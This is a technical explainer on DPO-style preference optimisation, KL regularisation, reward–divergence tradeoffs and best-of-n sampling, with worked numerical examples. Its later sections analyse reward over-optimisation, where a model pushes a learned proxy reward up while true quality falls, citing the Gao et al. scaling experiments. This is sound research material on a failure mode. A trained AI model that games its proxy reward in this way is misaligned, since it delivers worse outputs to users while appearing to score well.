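If rewards lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's expected reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R. The reference model has zero penalty, so the optimal policy's penalty, which is λ times its divergence from the reference, can't exceed its gain in reward. Its divergence is therefore at most 2R/λ, or 20 nats per sequence when R = 1 and λ = 0.1. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound R, so this argument doesn't give a limit for DPO.

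### Responses that nobody labelled

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it does not determine the KL divergence, even when the labels are noisy and the margin is fitted perfectly. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and annotators have compared only the first two. If they choose the first 75% of the time and β = 1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10 nats.

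| | Preferred | Rejected | Never labelled | Margin, nats | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A small move | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| A large move | 0.04 | 0.0133 | 0.9467 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

Both trained policies make the preferred response three times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. One is still very close to the reference model. The other produces the unlabelled response 95% of the time, although the dataset contains no evidence about that response's quality.

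Any policy of the form (3u, u, 1 − 4u) has the same loss. As u shrinks towards zero, the divergence approaches log 5, about 1.61 nats, because the policy puts nearly all its probability on the unlabelled response, which has probability 0.2 under the reference. This limit is low only because the reference gives that response a fairly high probability. If a model put all its probability on a 200-token response with a reference log-probability of −139 nats, the divergence would be 139 nats.

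*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument with linear algebra. Each preference pair constrains one difference between log-ratios, and there are far more possible responses than pairs. Under mild conditions on the data, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, including some that put weight on responses outside the dataset.

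Song and colleagues show that a policy's implicit rewards can be nearly accurate on the labelled responses while its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. In their proof, the reference gives positive probability to two responses and none to a third. The implicit rewards of the first two are too low by the same small amount, and the missing probability goes to the third, which makes the divergence infinite. If the error is 0.01, the probability of each of the first two responses is multiplied by exp(−0.01/β), which moves 9.5% of the total probability to the third at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.01. With a real language model as the reference, the divergence would be large instead of infinite.

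*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward. The paper also describes it as an advantage that the loss does not depend on how the responses were generated. DPO can therefore train on another model's responses, but the loss does not measure the responses that the trained model now generates.

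In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that the two methods have the same objective only under a further condition, that the RLHF optimum ranks every pair as the annotators do. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability 30 nats below that of the rejected one. With 75% agreement among annotators and β = 0.1, the optimum narrows this gap by only 11 nats, so it still ranks the pair wrongly. A larger β makes this limitation worse. But the two methods still have the same optimum, because the DPO loss on such noisy labels is also lowest when the gap narrows by 11 nats. DPO and RLHF differ because of one-sided labels, missing responses and incomplete training.

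### When both labelled responses become less likely

In the large move above, the probability of the preferred response fell from 40% to 4%. Preferred responses often become less likely in real training too, and the margin grows because the log-probability of the rejected response falls faster. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must have become more likely.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reproduced this without a language model, in a tree of choices with three actions at each step. The dataset contained a single preference between two paths. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate the preferred path, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC (a related method that uses a hinge loss). All three moved substantial probability to paths outside the dataset and made the labelled paths less likely.

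A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a bad sign. The reference model has often been fine-tuned on the preferred responses. If they resemble its own samples, their average log-ratio is approximately

average log-ratio of preferred responses ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is minus the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so the average log-ratio must fall as soon as the model departs from the reference. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, quality improved at first as this average fell, then declined.

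Song and colleagues describe a case in which a fall in the preferred response's probability is the right outcome. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model's log-probabilities are linear in those features. The reference gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose annotators compare only the second and third responses and prefer the second. A margin of one nat between those two then produces probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The preferred response has fallen from one third to 24%, and the most likely response is now the first, which nobody labelled. If true quality is linear in the same features, the first response is the best one. If it isn't, the model has put most of its probability on the first response because of a false pattern.

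The bad outcome is most visible when responses have to follow a strict format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared how often DPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which trains on the model's own fresh samples, produced validly formatted output on unfamiliar prompts at several strengths of regularisation. The paper reports a critical failure of DPO and attributes it to low β, with which the preferred response can lose probability while every other completion changes without supervision. Under GRPO, badly formatted samples immediately received a reward of −1. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues of an extreme case, in which DPO's implicit rewards tend to infinity and even the preferred responses end up with almost no probability.

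### Giving the margin a finite target

IPO, the method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, solves the problem of one-sided labels. Its objective replaces the reward with the probability of winning against a fixed policy, minus τ times the KL divergence. τ has the same role as λ, but a probability can't exceed one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the intuitive difference between the methods: DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term, whereas IPO's preferences are bounded. The loss for a pair is

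(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

The target margin is 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01. The squared error also penalises margins above the target, which the DPO loss never does for a pair with a single label. If a pair is labelled one way 75% of the time and the other way 25% of the time, the margin that minimises the loss is half the target.

Implementations of IPO differ by a factor of two in their target for Δ. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write the loss as (βΔ − 1)², which is smallest when Δ = 1/β. At β = 0.1 the target is therefore 10 nats, twice that of the original loss at τ = 0.1.

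Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss but assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong. Kruzhilov lists this variant as cDPO, from a 2023 proposal by Mitchell:

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

Its slope is β(σ(βΔ) − (1 − ε)), which is zero at

Δ = (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε)

With 10% label smoothing, the optimal margin is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01. Smoothing thus restores the textbook relationship between β and the optimal margin even with one label per pair, although the user has to supply the smoothing rate ε.

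Both losses depend only on Δ, so neither restrains the unlabelled response, and the small and large moves in the table have equal losses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique minimum when the responses in the data are exactly those the reference can produce, and their appendix gives a three-response example where the minimum is not unique without that condition. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO for keeping the probability ratio between two responses near its reference value without keeping the policy itself near the reference.

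### Adding a likelihood term

To stop the preferred response from becoming less likely, one can reward its probability directly:

−log σ(βΔ) − α · log π(y_w | x)

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, weighted by α. In the three-response example with a very small α, this term selects (0.75, 0.25, 0) from all the policies with the best margin. The unlabelled response can no longer take most of the probability and instead gets none. The KL divergence is 0.35 nats, more than three times that of the small move.

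Another version applies the likelihood term to responses sampled from the reference model. Up to a constant, this adds a penalty of α · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the trained model assigns little probability to responses that the reference often gives. In the example, a very small α now selects exactly (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that even this version does not prevent over-optimisation in general. The existing guarantees for it assume that the set of available models is convex, which is not true of language models. The paper shows that these guarantees can fail without convexity.

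### Sampling from the model during training

The most direct remedy is to measure the missing quantity and penalise it. Song and colleagues do this in HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), which minimises

−log σ(βΔ) + c · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term uses the labelled pairs. The second uses responses that the model in training generates to prompts from the dataset, and compares their log-probabilities under that model and the reference model. These responses need no labels or reward model, but generating them adds time to training.

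The HyPO experiments used Pythia models, three random seeds and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments.

| Model | Method | KL, nats per sequence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had moved at least 1.3 nats per token from the reference. At the two model sizes, HyPO reduced the divergence by 40% and 29%, and it had a higher win rate than DPO at both. It also drifted less over five epochs. Its win rate remained below published results for PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm.

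The average divergence from the reference can be small even when the probability of a rare response changes greatly. Suppose a response has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference, and training raises it to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.94 nats, because the large log-ratio for that response is weighted by its 1% probability. If the reward for that response is badly wrong, a KL penalty does little to prevent the increase.

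### Chi-squared preference optimisation and coverage

Huang and colleagues therefore change the penalty itself. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (z − 1)² over samples from the reference, where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. It grows with z, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of z.

Their method, χPO, combines the two divergences. In the loss, it replaces log z with

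φ(z) = z + log z

and leaves the rest of DPO almost unchanged:

−log σ(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l))

Making a response a thousand times as likely as it is under the reference model adds 6.9β to its implicit reward in DPO, but about 1,000β in χPO, so the same reward difference leads to a much smaller increase in probability under χPO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exact optimum under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. Under χPO's combined KL and χ² penalty, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor. The limit on decreases is about the same for both, so χPO mainly limits increases. χPO also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to twice the largest possible reward.

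The guarantee depends on coverage, which describes how well the reference model's samples represent the responses of some other policy. Huang and colleagues measure it by the coefficient

C = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), with y sampled from π

C equals 1 for the reference itself, 1.2 for the small move in the three-response example and 4.5 for the large one. A policy that always gives a single response with reference probability p has C = 1/p, so a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has C = 1,000,000. Lower values mean better coverage.

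For any comparison policy, if β is chosen suitably and χPO trains on n labelled pairs of responses sampled from the reference, the model's reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is larger when the data cover the policy's responses less well. The trained model will therefore be nearly as good as any policy whose responses the data cover well, and a policy with ten times the C needs ten times as many pairs for the same bound. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even when a good policy is well covered. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which DPO fails at every β, because each value either allows over-optimisation or keeps the model too close to the reference.

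The result holds only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the model class contains the optimal policy, and implicit rewards have a bounded range over all responses, including unlabelled ones. The last condition matters because the new loss does not by itself remove the freedom in the three-response example. If both labelled probabilities shrink towards zero in the ratio three to one, the χPO loss also approaches its minimum. The bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on the C of a policy that nobody knows in advance. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids the need to know C but gives a weaker bound, proportional to C/√n.

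### The regular relationship in practice

Despite this freedom, the final KL divergence does depend on β in experiments with a fixed training recipe. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. The KL divergence after one epoch depended clearly on β under all three losses, and models trained with IPO generally ended closer to the reference than those trained with the other two. In Kruzhilov's sweep, the relationship was also regular above the dead zone and the peak that follows it.

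A smaller β usually lets the policy move farther from the reference before the pairs saturate, and the optimiser explains much of this regularity. The loss may have infinitely many minima, but training starts at the reference model and follows one path, and runs with the same data, model and optimiser tend to move in similar directions. An intermediate policy on that path need not resemble the worst policy with the same loss. This is a good reason to treat β as a usable control, but the distance each value produces has to be measured.

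At a given β, the distance from the reference model depends on the rest of the training setup, including model size. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones at the same values of β. Even if β = 0.1 keeps a large model within a KL limit, it may not do so for a small one. Checking this requires sampling responses from the small model.

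## How much reward a given divergence can buy

KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from the reference model, but not whether the gain in reward justified the move. The tradeoff is easiest to see when the reward is known exactly, so that a higher score always means a better response. Under a learned reward, true quality tends to rise and then fall as the divergence grows. When the reward is known, the relevant parameter is λ, the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. A DPO model lies on the curves described here only if training reaches the exact optimum.

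### The price of a nat

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(reward). The results are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478, which add up to 2.793. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The average reward is 0.292 + 2 × 0.529 = 1.35, and the KL divergence is

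0.179 · log(0.179/0.5) + 0.292 · log(0.292/0.3) + 0.529 · log(0.529/0.2) = 0.32 nats

The same calculation for other values of λ gives more points on the reward–divergence frontier. The last column shows the increase in reward from the row above, divided by the increase in KL.

| λ | A | B | C | Average reward | KL, nats | Reward per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 0 | |
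| 2 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 1.03 | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.34 |

Returns diminish quickly. The first 0.08 nats raise the reward by a third of a point, while the last 0.69 nats raise it by less than a quarter of a point.

The slope of the frontier at each point is λ. As 1/λ grows, the optimal policy's average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, and its KL divergence rises at 1/λ times that rate, so the ratio of the two rates is λ. If another nat of divergence added more than λ to the reward, the policy would not yet be optimal. The average slope is 1.3 between λ = 2 and λ = 1, and 0.70 between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

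The slope of reward against divergence grows without limit as the policy approaches the reference, so very small moves away from the reference add very little divergence for the reward they gain. A policy that always gives response C has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61 nats, and allowing more divergence than this does not increase the reward.

Every KL budget below that limit corresponds to one value of λ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that if a policy has the best penalised reward at some λ, no policy with equal or smaller divergence has a higher reward. One can therefore either set λ directly or choose a divergence and search for the λ that produces it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that RLHF systems often do the latter, adjusting λ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

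### The square-root law

For one family of rewards the whole frontier has a simple formula. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their density is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)), and the optimal policy multiplies it by exp(r/λ). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/λ = −(r − μ − σ²/λ)²/(2σ²) + constant

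The new distribution is also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². So

gain = σ²/λ

KL = σ²/(2λ²)

and eliminating λ gives

gain = σ√(2 · KL)

Halving λ doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. With σ = 1, a gain of 2 requires a divergence of 2 nats, a gain of 4 requires 8 nats and a gain of 10 requires 50 nats.

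These formulas also show how a single λ distributes divergence among prompts. At λ = 0.5, the optimal policy diverges by 2 nats on a prompt with σ = 1 and 8 nats on a prompt with σ = 2, for gains of 2 and 8. If each prompt had its own limit of 5 nats, the average divergence would be the same, but the average gain would fall from 5 to 4.7. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the average over prompts, which leads to a single λ, while *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) sets a limit for each prompt separately.

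Rewards are rarely exactly normal, but Mroueh proves that the square root remains a ceiling under a weaker condition. The rewards must be sub-Gaussian under the reference model, which means that for some σ and every number t,

log E[exp(t(r − μ))] ≤ σ²t²/2, with responses sampled from π_ref

Roughly, the tails of the distribution must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Every policy with a finite KL divergence then satisfies

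gain ≤ σ√(2 · KL)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a proof that takes only two steps. For any function f, the average of f under π is at most KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus log E[exp(f)] under the reference. Setting f = t(r − μ) with t positive gives

gain ≤ KL/t + σ²t/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 · KL).

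This proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so the ceiling applies to DPO, reinforcement learning and any future method. Mroueh points out that only a different reference model, whose rewards have heavier tails, can raise the ceiling.

A reward with a limited range always meets the condition, with σ equal to half the range. In the three-response example the range is 2, so σ = 1 and the ceilings on the gain at the four values of λ are 0.41, 0.80, 1.35 and 1.79. The actual gains are 0.33, 0.65, 1.06 and 1.30. Using the standard deviation of the rewards as σ can give a ceiling that is too low. Here the standard deviation is 0.78, which would give a ceiling of 0.63 at λ = 1, below the optimal policy's gain of 0.65.

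Most reward models end in a linear layer, as Mroueh notes, so their design doesn't limit the range of their scores. If the tails of the reward distribution are closer to exponential than to normal, the ceiling gains a linear term and becomes σ√(2 · KL) + c · KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls off. Each extra nat of divergence could then keep adding up to about c in reward.

### Estimating the frontier before training

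Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the ceiling with an exact expression for any reward. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio of each response is r/λ − log Z. Its average over the policy's own samples is KL(π ‖ π_ref), and its average over the reference model's samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Subtracting the second average from the first leaves

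gain = λ · (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π))

At λ = 1 in the example, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327 nats, which sum to the gain of 0.65. The paper overstates this result by presenting it as disproving the square-root law. For normal rewards, both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), so the exact expression reduces to σ²/λ, the same gain as before. The square-root law is therefore exact for normal rewards, and it gives an upper limit for other sub-Gaussian rewards.

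The more useful result is a way to draw the frontier without training anything. One samples many responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores them, and gives each a weight of exp(r/λ). Then

gain = weighted average reward − plain average reward

KL = weighted average reward / λ − log(average weight)

Repeating the calculation for several values of λ traces the curve, and averaging over prompts gives the frontier for a whole task. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimated gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Small values of λ required more samples because a few rare responses with high rewards account for most of the total weight.

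The divergence estimated by this method can never exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one sample. That limit is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.2 nats for 10,000. The DPO summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained were 45 and 69 nats from their reference models, so sampling from the reference can't be used to estimate how much reward was available at those divergences.

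### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no training either. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. The number n takes the place of λ, and a larger n increases both reward and divergence.

Its divergence follows from ranks. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. If ties are negligible, u is uniformly distributed for one random response, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this density is

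log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. For years, papers used this formula as the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing.

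The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. For long free-form answers, δ is usually small enough that the formula is accurate at any practical n. For yes-or-no questions or short labels, the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence, which makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

In the three-response example, best-of-n returns A only if every draw is A, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

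| n | Average reward | Frontier reward at the same KL | KL, nats | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.84 |

Best-of-n is nearly optimal, but how nearly depends on the distribution of rewards. With normally distributed rewards, it achieves 91% of the largest gain possible at the same divergence when n = 2, and 94% when n = 1,000. With exponentially distributed rewards, best-of-100 achieves only 76%. Best-of-n reweights responses by rank, so a response with an exceptionally high reward gets no more weight than one that barely outranks the rest.

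If the goal is to win comparisons against the reference model, only the ranking of responses by reward matters. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated the highest win rate possible at each divergence, treating rewards as continuous. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of comparisons. It falls furthest short of the optimum at n = 2, where it wins 66.7% and the optimal policy at the same divergence wins 67.6%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that, among methods that can only sample and score responses, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, but not for expected reward.

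For expected reward, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n with n = exp(KL) approaches the frontier as responses get longer. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is true of real language models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the case where tokens form a Markov chain. Yang and colleagues also prove, without either assumption, that if a policy stays within the KL budget and its reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/λ. Any method that gets close to the frontier must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of responses as the optimal policy.

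Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with their estimated frontier on TL;DR summarisation, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and on answering harmful prompts safely, using Zephyr-7B, a chat model. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward. Best-of-n was on or near the frontier at every n up to 10,000. Some of this agreement is automatic at the largest n, because a frontier estimated from 10,000 samples can't rise above the best of those samples.

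In the same experiments, even the best PPO and GRPO runs from large sweeps stayed well below the frontier at every divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with another reinforcement-learning algorithm by varying λ, and found almost the same reward at each divergence for both. Since PPO can fall well below the frontier, this agreement is weak evidence that either algorithm has reached it.

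Best-of-n is expensive because every answer requires n samples, and n grows exponentially with the divergence. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per answer. Gui and colleagues therefore train a model to imitate best-of-n, partly with the IPO loss on pairs made up of the best and worst of n samples. For such pairs they can calculate the average margin of the best-of-n policy exactly:

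(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

At n = 8 the margin between labelled responses is 18 nats, which corresponds to τ = 0.028 in the IPO loss. This is a rare case where theory gives the parameter without a search. The same policy has a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats from the reference model. The margin can be large while the divergence is very small because KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, and the policy almost never produces the worst ones, so they contribute little.

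Gui and colleagues also found that response length varied widely among trained models in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. Two models with the same reward and divergence can therefore differ in ways users notice.

### The sentiment experiment and later comparisons

Researchers used movie reviews to study this tradeoff before DPO existed. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a higher KL target for PPO made the generated reviews more positive but less fluent. Rafailov and colleagues then used a similar task to test how much reward DPO achieves for a given divergence.

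"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports an experiment in which GPT-2-large was fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, then trained to continue the opening of a review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier chose the preferred response in each training pair and also served as the true reward in evaluation. The 22 runs included DPO with β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and other baselines. Every 100 steps until convergence, the researchers measured the average reward and the KL divergence per sequence from the reference model.

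DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no error in its reward, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation.

The experiment ranked the algorithms but did not measure how close any of them came to the frontier. A rough calculation suggests that the frontier was very steep. If only one in twenty of the reference model's continuations was positive, a policy that kept just those would have a divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats. PPO's lowest KL target was already that high. The points came from checkpoints throughout training, so the curve reflects both β and training time and doesn't show the divergence for a given β.

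Later work on the same task found that DPO could be improved on. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which also used GPT-2-large, confirmed that DPO was efficient but obtained more reward at low divergence with a loss that controls the KL divergence token by token. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared trained models with the optimal policy. DPO gave too much probability to responses in the long tail of the reference model's distribution, and it matched the optimal policy less closely among the most likely responses than the paper's own method, EXO. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used the task to compare a collection of losses, with β from 0.025 to 1.

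On harder tasks the ranking of DPO and PPO is less clear. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) introduced P3O, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from differences in reward between pairs of responses. On TL;DR, DPO's divergence was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward, though that reward was learned. *D2PO* (2024) used four tasks with a known reward and 50,000 preference pairs. DPO finished with a higher reward than PPO on two tasks and a lower one on the other two. These final rewards weren't corrected for divergence, so they don't show which method gained more reward per nat. DPO did better on all four tasks when it trained on pairs freshly sampled from the current model and ranked by a reward model, instead of on a fixed dataset.

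## How far to move when the reward is learned from limited data

When the reward is known exactly, allowing more divergence never lowers the best attainable reward. In practice, training optimises a proxy reward, which is the score from a model fitted to a finite number of comparisons. This tends to raise true quality at first and then lower it. The gold reward is the score that researchers treat as the truth, and over-optimisation is the range in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

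### Why quality rises and then falls

Random error in the proxy doesn't by itself make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold reward rises on average half as much as the proxy, and keeps rising for as long as the proxy does.

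Quality can fall only if the reward model's error changes as the trained model moves away from the reference model. Suppose the amount of detail in the reference model's answers, z, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and true quality is z − 0.1z², because detail helps until the answer becomes bloated. A reward model trained on these answers might learn simply that more detail is better, and score each answer as z. Among the reference model's answers, these scores would have a correlation of 0.99 with true quality, so a test on such answers would show almost nothing wrong.

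Optimising this score with a KL penalty shifts the average of z from 0 to m = 1/λ and produces a divergence of m²/2 nats. The proxy gain is m, and the gold gain is m − 0.1m².

| λ | KL, nats | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

Quality peaks at a divergence of 12.5 nats, where the average answer is more detailed than all but about three in ten million of the reference model's answers. Realistic preference datasets contain few answers that detailed. The data supported the rule "more detail is better" only in the range they covered, and the optimised model's average answer is outside that range.

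Reward errors among the highest-scoring responses harm the policy most, because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/λ) and a small λ puts nearly all the weight on them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxy rewards that are wrong in different parts of the reward range. When a proxy is inaccurate near the top, the win rate can look acceptable at a small divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. Comparisons between two good answers are therefore more useful for training the proxy than comparisons between a good answer and a bad one.

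### The first measured curves

Measuring the fall with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

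With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. The table below gives the fitted curves for the gold reward in terms of d = √KL, where the coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. The other rows follow from these formulas.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold gain | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
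| Share of peak gain at half the peak's KL | 91% | 95% |
| Share of peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 83% | 92% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The peak is broad. Stopping at half the best divergence loses 5–9% of the possible gain, while going to twice that divergence loses 8–17%. When the peak's location is uncertain, it is therefore better to stop short of it than to overshoot.

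Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They expect the formula for reinforcement learning to fail very close to the reference model, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The detail example above happens to follow the best-of-n formula exactly, with a = 1.41 and b = 0.2.

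In their account, noise lowers a, the initial rate of improvement, while the b term, which eventually pulls the curve down, comes mostly from the proxy's failure on responses unlike its training data. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher.

The curves also show why the same KL budget doesn't suit every method. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve quality, and also to damage it. Changes to the model that are unrelated to the reward still add to the divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

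### A penalty compared with stopping early

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on the divergence a run had reached. A run with a larger λ settled at a smaller divergence, and its gold reward was about the same as that of an unpenalised run at that divergence. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward.

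In that setting, a penalty and an early stop are two ways to choose a point on the same curve. Early stopping takes less compute to tune, because a single run with saved checkpoints passes through many divergences, while each value of λ needs its own run. But it requires someone to evaluate the checkpoints with something better than the proxy. A penalty holds the model near one divergence without that evaluation, but that divergence may not be the right one.

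I would be wrong to call the penalty useless on this evidence, and Gao and colleagues don't.

They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO already limits how far each update can move from the previous policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training without a reference model, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness in the model's outputs. Well-tuned runs with a KL penalty moved quickly at first and then slowly, while runs with the bonus were fragile. A 2.8B-parameter Pythia model over-optimised severely at divergences similar to those the 1B and 6.9B models reached without immediately collapsing. A KL budget that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another from the same family.

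Collecting new labels changes the curve. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds of training, each starting with a reward model retrained on fresh comparisons and each covering a distance d/k. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gold reward rises by b·d·log k over a single round. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later work by Wolf and colleagues, where repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller improvements each time.

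### Over-optimisation without a reward model

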